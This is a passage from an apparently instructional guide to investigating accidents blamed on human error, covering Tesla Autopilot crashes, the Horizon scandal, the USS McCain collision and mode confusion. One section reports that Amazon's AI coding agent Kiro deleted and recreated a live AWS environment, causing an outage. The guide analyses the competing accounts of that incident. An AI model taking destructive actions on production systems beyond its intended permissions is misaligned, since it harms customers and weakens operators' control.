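NHTSA ignored its own caution when it wrote, on its web page about automated vehicles, that their potential to save lives is "rooted in one critical and tragic fact", namely that 94 per cent of serious crashes are due to human error.

In January 2022, Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, publicly called NHTSA's continued use of the figure dangerous because it relieved everybody else of responsibility, including the transport department itself (*NTSB’s Homendy Calls DOT’s Serious Crash Stat Misleading*, an Associated Press report published by Transport Topics). She told Streetsblog that "all of the AV people" had taken up the figure from NHTSA's page to argue that their cars would fix the problem (*‘It Ain’t 94 Percent’*, 2022). She accepted that road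 users are responsible for their decisions, but wanted planners, designers, engineers and regulators to answer for theirs too.

NHTSA promised to change the wording and removed the figure within days. On 27 January the department published a National Roadway Safety Strategy that adopted the "Safe System Approach", under which everyone who designs, regulates or uses the roads shares responsibility for preventing deaths. In a statement that day, Homendy welcomed the strategy but called for swift action (NTSB, 2022).

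The statistic is a real result from a careful survey, although people described it wrongly, and some critics have overcorrected. Vice called it "made up". Green argues that NHTSA inflated the driver's share by counting every crash that a driver had the "last chance" to avoid. That phrase does not appear in Singh's summary, which refers to the last failure in the chain. NHTSA's research note also defined the critical event as one that makes a collision unavoidable "given reasonable driving skills", a less demanding standard than the one Green attributes to it.

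None of this shows whether automated cars crash less often than human drivers. A machine that replaces the driver may avoid the driver's mistakes but make others, and it will still meet hidden junctions and icy roads. Finding out requires comparing crash rates over the same kinds of roads and journeys. Researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reported in 2025 that over 56.7 million miles its cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had in the same areas. That result does not apply to cars that need a person to supervise them.

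### Questions to ask about such a figure

An investigator who finds a percentage for human error in a report, a press statement or a lawyer's letter should ask:

1. Who made the original count, and can anyone still examine the data?
2. Which accidents did they include, and do those resemble the present one?
3. How many causes could they record for each accident? If only one, the percentages for people and equipment had to compete.
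4. Did they record the last failure, or everything without which the accident would not have happened?
5. Whom did they count as the human: the operator alone, or also designers, mechanics and managers? Did they include illness?
6. What standard did they hold the operator to, and did they hold the equipment to one as demanding?
7. How thoroughly did they inspect the equipment?
8. What percentages did they give for the other causes, and how certain were they?
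9. Does the person quoting the figure say "caused" where the original said "involved" or "critical reason"?
10. What does the figure add to the evidence about this operator? Even a sound average for thousands of crashes cannot establish what one driver saw or did.

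## Testing a company's first account against the system's records

A company involved in a failure often explains it publicly within days, months before investigators report. The company usually sees the data first and expects to be sued. Its account may still be accurate, so an investigator should check each claim before accepting or dismissing it. When the company blames the user, four steps cover most of this checking.

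1. Separate fact from inference. Write out each claim and mark it as something a machine recorded or as somebody's conclusion. Then look for relevant facts that the company left out. After the loss of Lion Air Flight 610 in 2018, Boeing referred airlines to an existing procedure for pilots without naming the software that had pushed the aircraft's nose down.
2. Ask who holds the data. Find out which records exist, who can read them and whether anything deletes them automatically. Have a specialist copy them before anyone switches the equipment on.
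3. Ask when and how often the system warned the operator. A warning matters most if it concerned this hazard and came early enough to act on.
4. Compare the statement with what the company changed afterwards. A company that blames one person and then changes a rule for everybody has found a condition that other people shared. This is not an admission, since companies also make changes out of caution or to satisfy a regulator. American courts generally refuse to treat a later repair as proof of fault, partly to avoid discouraging repairs.

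The records can count against the operator too, as streaming data did when they contradicted the Uber test driver's account.

### Tesla's statements after Mountain View

On 23 March 2018, Walter Huang was driving a Tesla Model X on Highway 101 in Mountain View, California. He was using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that controls speed and steering while the driver supervises. The car left its lane and hit a concrete barrier, and Huang died. Fortune's *The Tesla Autopilot Crash Investigation* (2018), a timeline of the public statements, records that the NTSB sent two investigators on 27 March and said it was unclear whether the automation had been active.

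Tesla gave its own account three days later. The Los Angeles Times (2018) reported the company as saying that Huang had received several visual warnings and one audible warning to hold the wheel "earlier in the drive". Tesla said that the logs showed no hands on the wheel for the last six seconds, and that Huang had a clear view of the barrier for about five seconds and 150 metres but did nothing. It also pointed out that the highway's crash cushion had not been replaced since an earlier accident crushed it. In April the company went further, saying that the crash could have happened only if Huang was "not paying attention to the road".

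Most of the recorded facts hold up. Covering 150 metres in five seconds means travelling at about 67 mph, close to the speed investigators later found. But the car detected hands by measuring the turning force on the wheel, so it could miss a light grip. It is reasonable to infer that Huang had let go, but the records only establish that the car detected no hands.

The timing of the warnings changes the picture more. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, quoted by EEJournal, the car gave two visual alerts and one audible alert during the final stretch of Autopilot use, which lasted almost 19 minutes without a break. All three came more than 15 minutes before the crash, and none concerned the barrier. KQED reports that in the last minute the car detected Huang's hands three times, for 34 seconds in total, but not in the final six seconds. Tesla's phrase "earlier in the drive" was accurate,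 but a reader could easily imagine Huang ignoring alarms as he headed for the barrier.

Tesla also said that Huang took no action, but did not explain what Autopilot had done. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tesla's Autopilot failed distracted driver, report says* reports the NTSB's finding that the car steered left into the paved area between the motorway and an exit ramp, then accelerated to 71 mph. The Nation Thailand's *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says* notes that Autopilot had made a similar movement at that spot days earlier. This counts against both Autopilot, because the steering fault was repeatable, and Huang, because he had reason to watch for it. Tesla said he had told his family that Autopilot was unreliable there.

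### Why the NTSB removed Tesla

The NTSB lets manufacturers join an investigation as "parties" because their engineers understand the equipment. In return, the manufacturers agree not to release investigative information themselves. In a letter to Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, the NTSB (2018) described how Tesla lost its party status. The agency's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, telephoned Musk on 6 April, objected to an earlier release of crash data and explained that the NTSB typically removes parties that break the rules. Musk said that Tesla wanted to remain a party. Tesla issued another statement on or about 10 April, and the next day Sumwalt told Musk that the NTSB was revoking the company's party status.

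Sumwalt objected that Tesla's statement was incomplete and analytical, and that it speculated about the cause. He did not accuse Tesla of inventing data. Tesla maintained that it had withdrawn by choice. It accused the NTSB of caring more about headlines than safety and said it would complain to Congress (Fortune, 2018).

The NTSB took a risk in removing Tesla from the investigation, because it needed the company's help. Tesla stored the car's data in a proprietary format that only the company could read (Fortune, 2018). In aircraft investigations, crash-proof recorders make investigators much less dependent on the manufacturer. The NTSB kept working with Tesla on two other investigations and published detailed vehicle data from Mountain View in June.

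In February 2020 the Board attributed the crash to Autopilot's limitations, Huang's overreliance on the system, and his distraction, probably by a game on his phone, according to ISHN, a safety trade magazine. It listed Tesla's ineffective monitoring of the driver's engagement as a contributing factor. *Tesla autopilot coupled with cell phone distraction caused fatal crash, says NTSB* (Beene and Levin, 2020) adds that the Board wanted Apple and other phone makers to do more about distraction.

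Tesla was therefore right that Huang was distracted, but wrong to treat his distraction as the whole explanation. An attentive driver could probably have steered away from the barrier, but would not have needed to if the car had stayed in its lane.

The Board warned that drivers would keep misusing Autopilot unless Tesla monitored them better. In December 2023, after an investigation by NHTSA, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to add alerts and controls meant to keep drivers attentive, though it disputed the regulator's analysis. The recall confirms that the weakness affected other drivers too, but it is poor evidence of what Tesla believed in April 2018, because it was made under pressure more than five years later.

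### The missing data in Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

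At the trial in July 2025, Tesla said that the crash "had nothing to do with Tesla's Autopilot technology" and blamed a distracted driver, according to Fortune (2025). Blaming the driver had worked before, in the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that the driver in that case had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla. Benavides and Angulo, however, were bystanders, so the jury in their case had no careless plaintiff to blame.

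The evidence against McGee was strong. In its motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) stressed that he was speeding in the dark and pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control. He had never read the manual, had disregarded alerts that night, and admitted that he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention. The claim that Autopilot had "nothing to do with" his inattention was an inference, and testing it required the car's record.

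When a Tesla crashes, its Autopilot computer packs data into a file called a snapshot and sends it to the company. Tesla's engineers can turn this into a video of what the car detected and planned to do. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) describes the plaintiffs' difficulty getting the data and video from one crash. They began asking for both in May 2023. Tesla searched its servers using two identifiers, found no snapshot and concluded that the car had never sent one, although the company had received it on the night of the crash.

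Thadani and Siddiqui's *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* traces what happened to the copies of the crash data. After Tesla's server confirmed receipt, the car marked its own copy for deletion, which is routine. A Tesla software engineer testified that someone at the company had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the central copy. About two months after the crash, a Florida Highway Patrol investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician gave him a thumb drive and told him the data were corrupted. The technician later attested that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer. Tesla withdrew his testimony after finding evidence that the computer had transmitted data during the visit.

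The plaintiffs obtained both computers from the Highway Patrol in 2024. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot unit to see what it held. A hacker advising the plaintiffs, known online as greentheonly, objected that this could destroy the evidence. He worked from a forensic copy instead and within minutes found the key data and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot.

Both sides then claimed the record supported their case. In the video, the car detects a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian at about 116 feet, yet plans a path straight through the parked SUV. Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, argued that a driver watching the road would have had plenty of time to react. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Brett Schreiber, argued that the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending.

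At 62 mph a car covers about 91 feet a second, so a warning at 170 feet would have given McGee less than two seconds to look up, understand and brake, which might not have been enough. The plaintiffs also said that the radar had detected the SUV from more than 350 feet. A warning at that distance would have been considerably more useful, allowing nearly four seconds. An attentive driver might have noticed the danger from even farther away, since signs and reflectors marked the end of the road.

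The plaintiffs alleged a deliberate cover-up, which, if proven, would be evidence of scapegoating. Tesla called its failure a reasonable mistake or, at worst, negligence. Judge Beth Bloom found insufficient evidence of intent but ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' costs of retrieving the data. Whether or not the company's first answer was honest, an investigator who accepted it would not have seen the video.

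### What the jury decided, and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury assigned 33 per cent of the fault to Tesla and 67 per cent to McGee, the driver, who had settled separately. The verdict made Tesla liable for $243 million, about $43 million as its share of the compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. The size of that award can obscure the jury's finding that the driver was mostly at fault. Fortune (2025) reported from the court filings that Tesla had refused the plaintiffs' offer to settle for $60 million.

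The plaintiffs said that the car lacked three things it needed: a limit on where drivers could use Autopilot, a camera to check that they were watching the road, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. Tesla replied that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash, and that McGee's foot on the accelerator overrode the car's safety features. That reply is strongest against the braking proposal. A limit on where Autopilot worked would have applied before McGee reached for his phone, leaving him to do all the driving. Nobody can know whether he would then have kept his eyes on the road, and Tesla dismissed the plaintiffs' expert opinions on this point as speculation.

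The data dispute makes the verdict harder to interpret. According to Tesla, Judge Bloom ruled that the company's handling of the data was irrelevant to punitive damages, but let the plaintiffs argue that it showed Tesla knew of defects in the car. One of the plaintiffs' experts, Mary Cummings, later told the press she thought the jury saw the punitive damages as a response to a cover-up. If she was right, most of the $243 million reflects the jury's view of Tesla's conduct after the crash. The division of fault is better evidence about the crash, though the cover-up accusations may have influenced that too.

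In February 2026, Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July, business groups supported the company in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), arguing that the verdict would deter manufacturers from adding safety features. They also noted that Florida law requires a design to be judged by the technology available at the time of manufacture. A better system introduced later therefore does not by itself prove that the 2019 car was defective, though it may be useful to a safety investigator. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) listed the appeal as pending in August.

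### Amazon, Kiro and "user error"

In mid-December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, stopped working after engineers let an AI coding agent make changes. The agent, Kiro, is an Amazon product that can act on a user's behalf. The Financial Times reported the disruption in February 2026, and Amazon published a rebuttal on its website. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* describes both accounts.

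| Point | Financial Times account | Amazon's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | A 13-hour interruption to a system that customers used | A brief, "extremely limited" event affecting one service in one region |
| What happened | Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment | A misconfigured role caused the problem |
| Part played by AI | Engineers let the agent act without intervention | A coincidence, since any tool or manual action could have done the same |
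| Permissions | AI tools had the same permissions as the operator | The engineer had "broader permissions than expected" |
| A second incident | AWS had at least two such outages | No second event affected AWS |

The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. The affected service, Cost Explorer, lets customers track their spending, so an outage could last 13 hours and still do little harm. Amazon said no customer had contacted it about the interruption. An AWS spokesperson told GeekWire that the second incident had happened elsewhere in Amazon. The accounts still disagree about where that incident happened and what caused it.

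The main disagreement is over the phrase "user error". By Amazon's own account, a role had the wrong permissions. A role is a set of rights that an administrator or an automated process can assign. Amazon did not say who had configured this one, and the phrase "broader than expected" does not specify whose expectation was meant. If the engineer configured the role, the error was partly theirs, but if somebody else did, the engineer used access that the company had wrongly provided and may not have known how far it extended.

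Amazon's claim that any tool could have caused the same problem is incomplete. Excessive permissions would let a person delete the environment too, but they do not explain the decision to delete it or show that a person trying to fix the same fault would have made that decision. Amazon also said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. An engineer who read a clear request to delete a live system and approved it made a serious mistake. The same judgment would not apply to an engineer who approved a vague request or was working with a setting that suppressed such requests.

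According to the Financial Times, the engineers involved in the December disruption did not need a second person's approval, although such changes would normally require it. Afterwards, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production systems (those that serve real customers) and added staff training. This supports Amazon's argument that the weakness lay in access control and was not specific to AI. It also weakens the case for blaming a "user", because the company is responsible for deciding whether one person may change a live system alone.

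Amazon sells Kiro to customers, so it had a commercial interest in the distinction. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that managers had set a goal for 80 per cent of developers to use Kiro every week. That goal does not show that anyone pressured this engineer to use Kiro on this task. Amazon does not always blame people; it attributed a larger outage in October 2025 to a bug in its automation software.

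Amazon has not released its internal post-mortem, and outsiders cannot settle the question of fault without it. Both "user error" and "the AI did it" are conclusions drawn from incomplete evidence. To test them, outsiders would need to know who had set the permissions and when, what Kiro displayed before acting, exactly what the engineer approved, whether the missing second approval was an exception or normal practice, and why the service took so long to restore.

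### Spring, Texas: the machine wrongly suspected

On 17 April 2021, a Tesla Model S left a residential road near Spring, Texas, hit a tree and caught fire. Two men died. Rescuers found one in the front passenger seat and the other in the back, and a local police official told reporters he was almost certain that nobody had been driving. News organisations around the world reported a driverless Tesla crash. Two days after the crash, Elon Musk said the data recovered so far showed that Autopilot had not been on, and that the street lacked the lane markings Autopilot needed.

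That statement contained claims that investigators could test, though after Mountain View a sceptic might have discounted it as another attempt to clear the car. The NTSB (2021) took a similar car to the site and found that the cruise control would engage but the automatic steering, which Autopilot also needs, would not. Footage from the owner's home security camera showed him getting into the driver's seat.

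The recovered crash data showed that someone had pressed the accelerator almost to the floor, and that the car had reached 67 mph in its last five seconds. The NTSB concluded in its final 2023 report that the owner had been driving. It attributed the crash to his excessive speed and loss of control, due to alcohol combined with two sedating antihistamines. The position of the bodies had led to the inference that the driver's seat was empty during the crash, but the driver had moved after the impact. The operator was responsible in this case, and the company's first account was right about Autopilot.

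### When the computer's record is wrong

Checking a statement against the records works only if the records are reliable. Britain's Post Office prosecuted sub-postmasters (people who ran its branches) because its Horizon accounting system showed money missing. Between 1999 and 2015, the Post Office and other prosecutors won convictions against more than 900 of them. Many had insisted that they could not explain the shortfalls.

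Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer's record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, on the advice of the Law Commission, which thought that most computer errors were either easy to detect or caused by somebody entering the wrong data. Courts then presumed that a computer was working unless there was evidence that it wasn't. So a sub-postmaster challenging a computer record had to point to a fault in a system whose error logs belonged to the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu.

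The presumption allowed defendants to challenge Horizon's reliability, but in practice they could seldom do so without documents that the Post Office failed to disclose. The presumption did not cause that failure. In December 2019 the High Court found that Horizon contained bugs that could create false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu's staff could alter branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more in 2024.

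Before treating a log as proof against the operator, an investigator can avoid the same mistake by asking for the system's known faults, its error reports and a list of everyone who can change its data. In January 2025, more than five years after the High Court's findings, the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on reforming the presumption, which still applied in criminal courts in England and Wales.

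## Reconstructing what the operator saw and knew

Investigators can establish what a machine did from reliable records, but an operator acts on what they believe it is doing. Investigators then need to work out what the operator believed at each moment, based on what the operator could see and hear, what they already knew and what else they were busy with.

### Local rationality

This work rests on the principle of local rationality, that people do what makes sense to them given their knowledge, goals and attention at the time. It builds on the economist Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, that people have too little knowledge, time and mental capacity to compare every option, so they settle for one that seems good enough. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker (2002), in *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents*, credits the principle to Simon and to a 1994 work by David Woods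 and colleagues. According to Neward's reading notes, Dekker's handbook for investigators, *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error*, tells them to ask why an action made sense to the person instead of what the person should have done.

Dekker illustrates the "should have" approach with the crash of American Airlines Flight 965, which hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in 1995 after turning left off its route. Boeing afterwards listed the instruments that would have revealed the turn, including the map display, the bank angle and every heading indicator. The list was accurate, but it did not explain why two trained pilots missed all of them. Dekker, following Woods, distinguishes data that were physically available from data that a person with several other tasks could have observed. He accepts that asking what might have prevented an accident is useful for choosing remedies, but it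 doesn't explain why the accident happened.

### The procedure

Dekker sets out five steps for a reconstruction. The version below reorders them slightly and adds interviews.

1. Build a timeline of system states from the records. Describe each event in the words that people in the trade would use, such as "the rudder moved to the centre". Avoid psychological terms such as "lost awareness" at this stage, because they already contain a conclusion. State where the timeline starts and why.
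2. Mark what was displayed, audible or hidden at each moment. Note where a display was and how large, and whether its alarms had been false before.
3. Add the operator's goals, knowledge and competing tasks. Find out what was normal at that stage of the work and whether any goals conflicted, such as punctuality and safety. Check whether the operator had ever used the relevant knowledge under pressure or had only read about it.
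4. Interview without leading. See each person separately and let them tell the whole story before showing them the records. "What were you looking at?" and "What did you expect to happen next?" are better questions than "Didn't you see the indicator?", which reveals the answer and sounds like an accusation.
5. Find where the operator's picture and the system's state parted, then explain why they parted there and why nothing brought them back together. General terms can come in now, provided that each one refers back to entries in the timeline.

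### The collision of USS John S. McCain

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned left across the path of the tanker Alnic MC while overtaking it in the Singapore Strait, and the two ships collided. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured. The destroyer's steering and engines worked throughout.

Sailors steered the ship from touch-screen consoles, though the helm also had a wheel. The helmsman normally controlled both steering and speed. At about 05:19 the captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, saw the helmsman struggling to do both and ordered a second sailor, at the neighbouring "lee helm" console, to take over the speed while the helmsman kept steering. During the change, control of the steering also moved to the lee helm without anyone noticing.

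The times below come from the US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports* of October 2017. Most of the detail about the screens and the crew's beliefs comes from Miller, Rose and colleagues, who investigated the collision for the news organisation ProPublica in 2019.

| Time | State of the ship | What the crew could see or hear | What the crew believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 05:20:39 | Lee helm takes the steering; rudder moves to the centre | Small green text on each console names the station in control | Only the speed control is moving |
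| 05:20:47 | Lee helm takes the left propeller shaft but not the right | Shaft settings on the screens | The transfer is under way |
| About 05:21 | Steering works, but only from the lee helm | The wheel has no effect; the helmsman calls out "loss of steering" | The steering has failed |
| 05:22:07 | Left shaft slows; right shaft keeps its speed | Separate settings for the two shafts | Both shafts are slowing |
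| 05:22:45 | Ship turns left faster | The ship is slowing less than expected | The steering is still at fault |
| 05:23:01 | A station at the stern takes the steering | Talk over headsets between the stations | The stern has control |
| 05:23:16 | Steering returns to the helm | A red override button, just pressed on the bridge | The button sends control to the stern |
| 05:23:27 | The stern takes the steering again | More talk over headsets | The stern has control |
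| 05:23:58 | Collision | | |

The crew misunderstood the state of the ship at two points. At 05:20:39, steering control shifted without their knowledge. The helmsman had been holding one to four degrees of right rudder against the current, so the ship drifted left once the rudder centred. Then at 05:22:07, the sailor at the lee helm obeyed an order to slow down, but the controls for the two shafts were no longer linked and he slowed only the left one. The ship had turned about 14 degrees before that order, and it turned another 33 in the next 80 seconds.

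The collision came three minutes and 19 seconds after the steering moved. The Washington Examiner's *'30 seconds'* reports that the crew could have avoided it until about half a minute before impact. That left them only roughly two and a half minutes to act after the helmsman reported to the officer in charge of the watch.

### Why they believed the steering had failed

The helmsman turned the wheel and the ship did not respond. He reported a loss of steering, as he had been trained to do. The officers had good reason to believe him, because the system had issued 63 alerts that month, most of them about the steering, and the ship was on its way to have technicians examine the system. Sanchez later recalled staring at an indicator that showed the rudder at zero while his ship swung left. The reading was correct, but the shaft settings that explained the turn were on another screen.

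The ship's steering mode made the unnoticed transfer possible. In the normal, computer-assisted mode, sailors at both consoles had to act before control of the steering could move. In backup manual mode, a sailor at any station could take control alone, so that the ship could still be steered if an attack destroyed the bridge. Sanchez had ordered backup manual at 04:36, after another false alarm. He distrusted the automation in crowded waters, and two other captains had told him they felt the same. According to Soule, crews on similar ships commonly used backup manual, although the written guidance treated the computer-assisted mode as normal.

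The NTSB found that pressing the emergency override button at the helm would have restored control there and probably avoided the collision (findings reprinted in PassageMaker's *NTSB report McCain collision*). The emergency procedure called for pressing it. But the helmsman told investigators he thought the button would send the steering to the stern, and many of his shipmates believed the same. So when an officer ordered the stern to take over, a sailor on the bridge pressed the button to help, which took the steering away from the people at the stern who had just gained it.

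"He should have pressed the button" is therefore true, but what the crew had learned explains why he didn't. The helmsman had joined the Navy that February and had steered the ship alone only six times. He could remember splitting the controls once or twice. The sailor at the lee helm and the supervisor standing beside them were on loan from a cruiser with a different console. The chief petty officer responsible for their training had received at most an hour of instruction. The NTSB found that the written procedures on the bridge did not describe how to transfer control between stations, and that the training did not ensure sailors could do it. It also found that the watch was acutely fatigued, particularly the sailor at the lee helm.

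### When testimony and records disagree

Critics object that a reconstruction of this kind can be a plausible story that no evidence could refute. As a criticism of the principle, this is fair. Dekker argues that an action must have made sense to the person, or they would not have done it, and no conceivable behaviour would contradict that. He also concedes that any reconstruction remains a "fictional story" in the sense that new evidence may overturn it. But a claim about what one helmsman knew at 05:21 is much more specific, and several kinds of evidence would count against it:

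- a witness or recording showing that somebody had told him the lee helm had the steering;
- a console log showing that he tried to take it back from there;
- training records showing that he had often made the same transfer correctly;
- trials in which sailors with similar training, given the same screens, found the fault within seconds.

The crew's behaviour fits the claim well. They switched to other steering units, announced the failure to the whole ship and sent sailors to the stern. These steps would have been pointless if anyone had known steering control was at the next console.

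A reconstruction also has to account for evidence that doesn't fit. Investigators of the Cali crash attributed the pilots' errors to haste, citing remarks from more than half an hour of recordings. Dekker objects that they chose remarks to suit the theme and ignored what happened in between. On the McCain, the helmsman, the sailor at the lee helm and a third sailor all denied touching any control that could have transferred the steering. The NTSB still concluded that someone at the lee helm had probably taken the steering unintentionally. Both the NTSB and the Navy ruled out a malfunction because the system's digital logs contained no sign of one. The NTSB's explanation is the most likely one, but it depends on the logs being complete. An unprompted transfer on another destroyer would seriously weaken it.

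Other conflicts may arise because a witness misremembers when something happened. The sailor at the lee helm remembered ticking the box that linked the two shafts, but the data showed them still separate when he slowed the ship. The Navy's timeline lists the throttles as matched at 05:23:24, so he may have remembered a real action but placed it too early.

Records can mislead as well. Several sailors said that before the collision the ship had switched on its "not under command" lights, which warn others that a vessel cannot manoeuvre. Navy Times' *New report blames Big Navy for fatal collision* (2019) reports that the log recorded the lights only ten minutes after the collision, and that the tanker's crew did not report seeing them. But *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018), by Singapore's Transport Safety Investigation Bureau, found that the tanker's master had seen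 red lights on the destroyer's mast before impact, though he could not say exactly when. The Navy's own timeline puts the order to switch on the lights at 05:22, before the collision, so somebody probably made the log entry late.

The two governments also disagreed about why the rudder swung hard left near the end, while it was being controlled from the stern. The Navy found that the console there was already set to 33 degrees left and that the sailor failed to check the setting before taking control. The Singapore investigators attributed the setting to a steering test made after the stern had taken over. The difference matters for judging the sailor, and the time of the 33-degree order would settle which explanation is right.

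The screens are harder to recover. ProPublica's *How We Reconstructed the Flawed Navigation Controls* describes a replica that its reporters built from manuals, photographs and interviews. They found it easy to miss which station had the steering and whether the shafts were linked. The manual did not mention the box for linking them. The replica helps show what was on display, but many of the ship's settings that night remain unknown, and nobody tested trained sailors on it.

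### Explaining a decision without excusing it

An action can make sense to the operator and still be wrong, as Psych Safety's *Local Rationality* points out. This answers another objection, that local rationality excuses everything because every action made sense to somebody. Applying the principle provides facts needed for a fair judgement, and some of them count against the operator.

Some of Sanchez's decisions that morning are easier to defend than others. Splitting the controls was sensible enough that the Navy later required every captain with this system to do it, although the NTSB criticised him for doing it so close to other ships. Choosing backup manual mode removed a safeguard, but other captains shared his reasons, and his ship's manual was three years out of date. He is much harder to defend for delaying the "sea and anchor detail", a larger team with specialist ship-handling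 skills. He wanted the crew to have more rest because he had heard about exhausted sailors on another destroyer, the USS Fitzgerald. But his navigator, operations officer and executive officer had all raised the risk with him and recommended calling the team earlier, and the Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision* states that the delay broke Navy policy. The substitution test addresses whether another captain would have done the same.

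The Fitzgerald had collided with a cargo ship, the Crystal, two months earlier, and seven sailors died. The officer in charge of the watch calculated that the Crystal would pass 1,500 yards away, possibly using the radar track of a different ship. That calculation explains the officer's confidence at 01:17. Three minutes later, a junior officer who could see the Crystal reported that it would cross their path, and then recommended slowing down. The officer in charge replied that slowing would complicate the picture of the surrounding traffic. A reconstruction can show why the officer in charge preferred the radar, but it also shows that a colleague on the same bridge gave the warning in time.

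### Punishments, probable cause and new throttles

The Navy's 2017 report stated that a captain's responsibility is absolute and that no single person bore full responsibility for the McCain collision. It named three causes: the crew lost situational awareness after making mistakes with the controls, failed to follow the rules for avoiding collisions, and knew the system poorly.

According to Miller and colleagues, the Navy removed Sanchez and his executive officer from their posts, demoted the helmsman and docked his pay. It charged Sanchez with homicide but dropped that charge just before his trial. He pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty, received a reprimand and forfeited $6,000. The chief petty officer in charge of training, Jeffery Butler, also pleaded guilty to dereliction, partly for failing to understand the system properly. He lost a rank, which cost him about $200,000 in retirement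 pay. The Navy also fired or forced out five senior commanders, four of them admirals. Miller and colleagues found no consequences for anyone who had developed or introduced the navigation system.

NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) identifies the probable cause as the Navy's lack of effective oversight of the destroyer, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. It lists the crew's loss of situation awareness, their failure to follow the emergency procedure, and the use of backup manual mode as contributing factors. The probable cause statement omits the touch screens, although the report separately finds that their design made the operators' errors more likely.

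In August 2019 the Navy announced that it would return its destroyers to physical throttles, after crews overwhelmingly said they preferred them (U.S. Naval Institute's *Navy reverting to physical throttles on destroyers after McCain collision*). It planned to refit 32 existing ships over seven years and to simplify their touch screens. A sailor using a pair of levers can see and feel whether the two shafts match, which would have helped at 05:22:07, but levers would not have shown the helmsman at 05:20:39 that the next console had the steering. To address that problem, the NTSB recommended written procedures for every transfer, proof that sailors could carry them out, and computer-assisted steering except in an emergency.

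## Examining the interface in accidents of mode confusion

A mode is a setting that determines what a machine does with a given input. Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005) compares an aircraft's modes to those of a universal remote control. Someone trying to turn on the DVD player presses the power button and turns off the television instead, because the remote is in television mode. In a cockpit, similar inputs in different modes can send the aircraft on drastically different paths.

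Mode confusion means acting on a mistaken belief about which mode an automated system is in, as the helmsman of the USS John S. McCain did when he turned a wheel that no longer controlled the rudder. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of *Behind Human Error*, classes the resulting mistakes as neither simple human error nor machine failure. They require both a user who has lost track of the mode and a device that responds differently to the same input depending on the mode. An investigator who finds that an operator mistook the mode therefore has to explain how both the operator and the device contributed.

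### Why modes catch people out

A simple device changes mode only when the user tells it to, so users can usually work out the mode by remembering what they last did. This doesn't work with cockpit automation, because the mode can change without any action by the pilot. For example, an autopilot climbing to a chosen altitude switches itself to level flight when it gets there. It may also change mode because a sensor reading crosses a limit or because the other pilot has pressed something.

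Nadine Sarter and David Woods, then at Ohio State University, studied how airline pilots cope with mode confusion. Their NASA report, Sarter and Woods (1993), includes a paper named after a question pilots ask: "How in the world did I ever get into that mode?" They argued that designers kept adding modes without giving pilots better ways to keep track of them. The cockpit usually shows a new mode as a short text label, which pilots have to look at and interpret, but they have little reason to look if they have not touched anything.

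When two modes look alike on the display, an operator can check it and still mistake one for the other. Telling pilots to check more often may help them catch automatic mode changes, but it will not help much with this problem.

In one study, Sarter and Woods had 20 airline pilots fly a simulated trip in a Boeing 737-300. They built the scenario around problems from reports they had already collected about the flight management system, the computer that guides the aircraft along its route. The pilots could make the system work in routine situations, but gaps in their knowledge and in their awareness of the current mode appeared when something unusual happened and time was short. Because the researchers chose situations they expected to be difficult, the study shows that qualified pilots have such gaps, but not how often the gaps matter on an ordinary flight.

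### How to audit the modes

An investigator can check an interface for these problems in four steps.

1. List the modes and every way into and out of each one. Use the engineering documents as well as the operator's manual, which may leave some transitions out.
2. Mark every transition that the operator did not command. Include changes the machine made by itself, changes a colleague made, and side effects of something the operator did for another purpose.
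3. Check the feedback for each marked transition. Find out whether the display showed the machine's actual state, unlike the valve light at Three Mile Island, and whether the new mode looked different from the old one. Note what else was competing for the operator's attention.
4. Search for earlier incidents, including those that ended safely. Pilots' reports, recorded flight data, manufacturers' service bulletins and the warnings that instructors pass on informally are all worth checking.

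### Air Inter 148: the same digits in two modes

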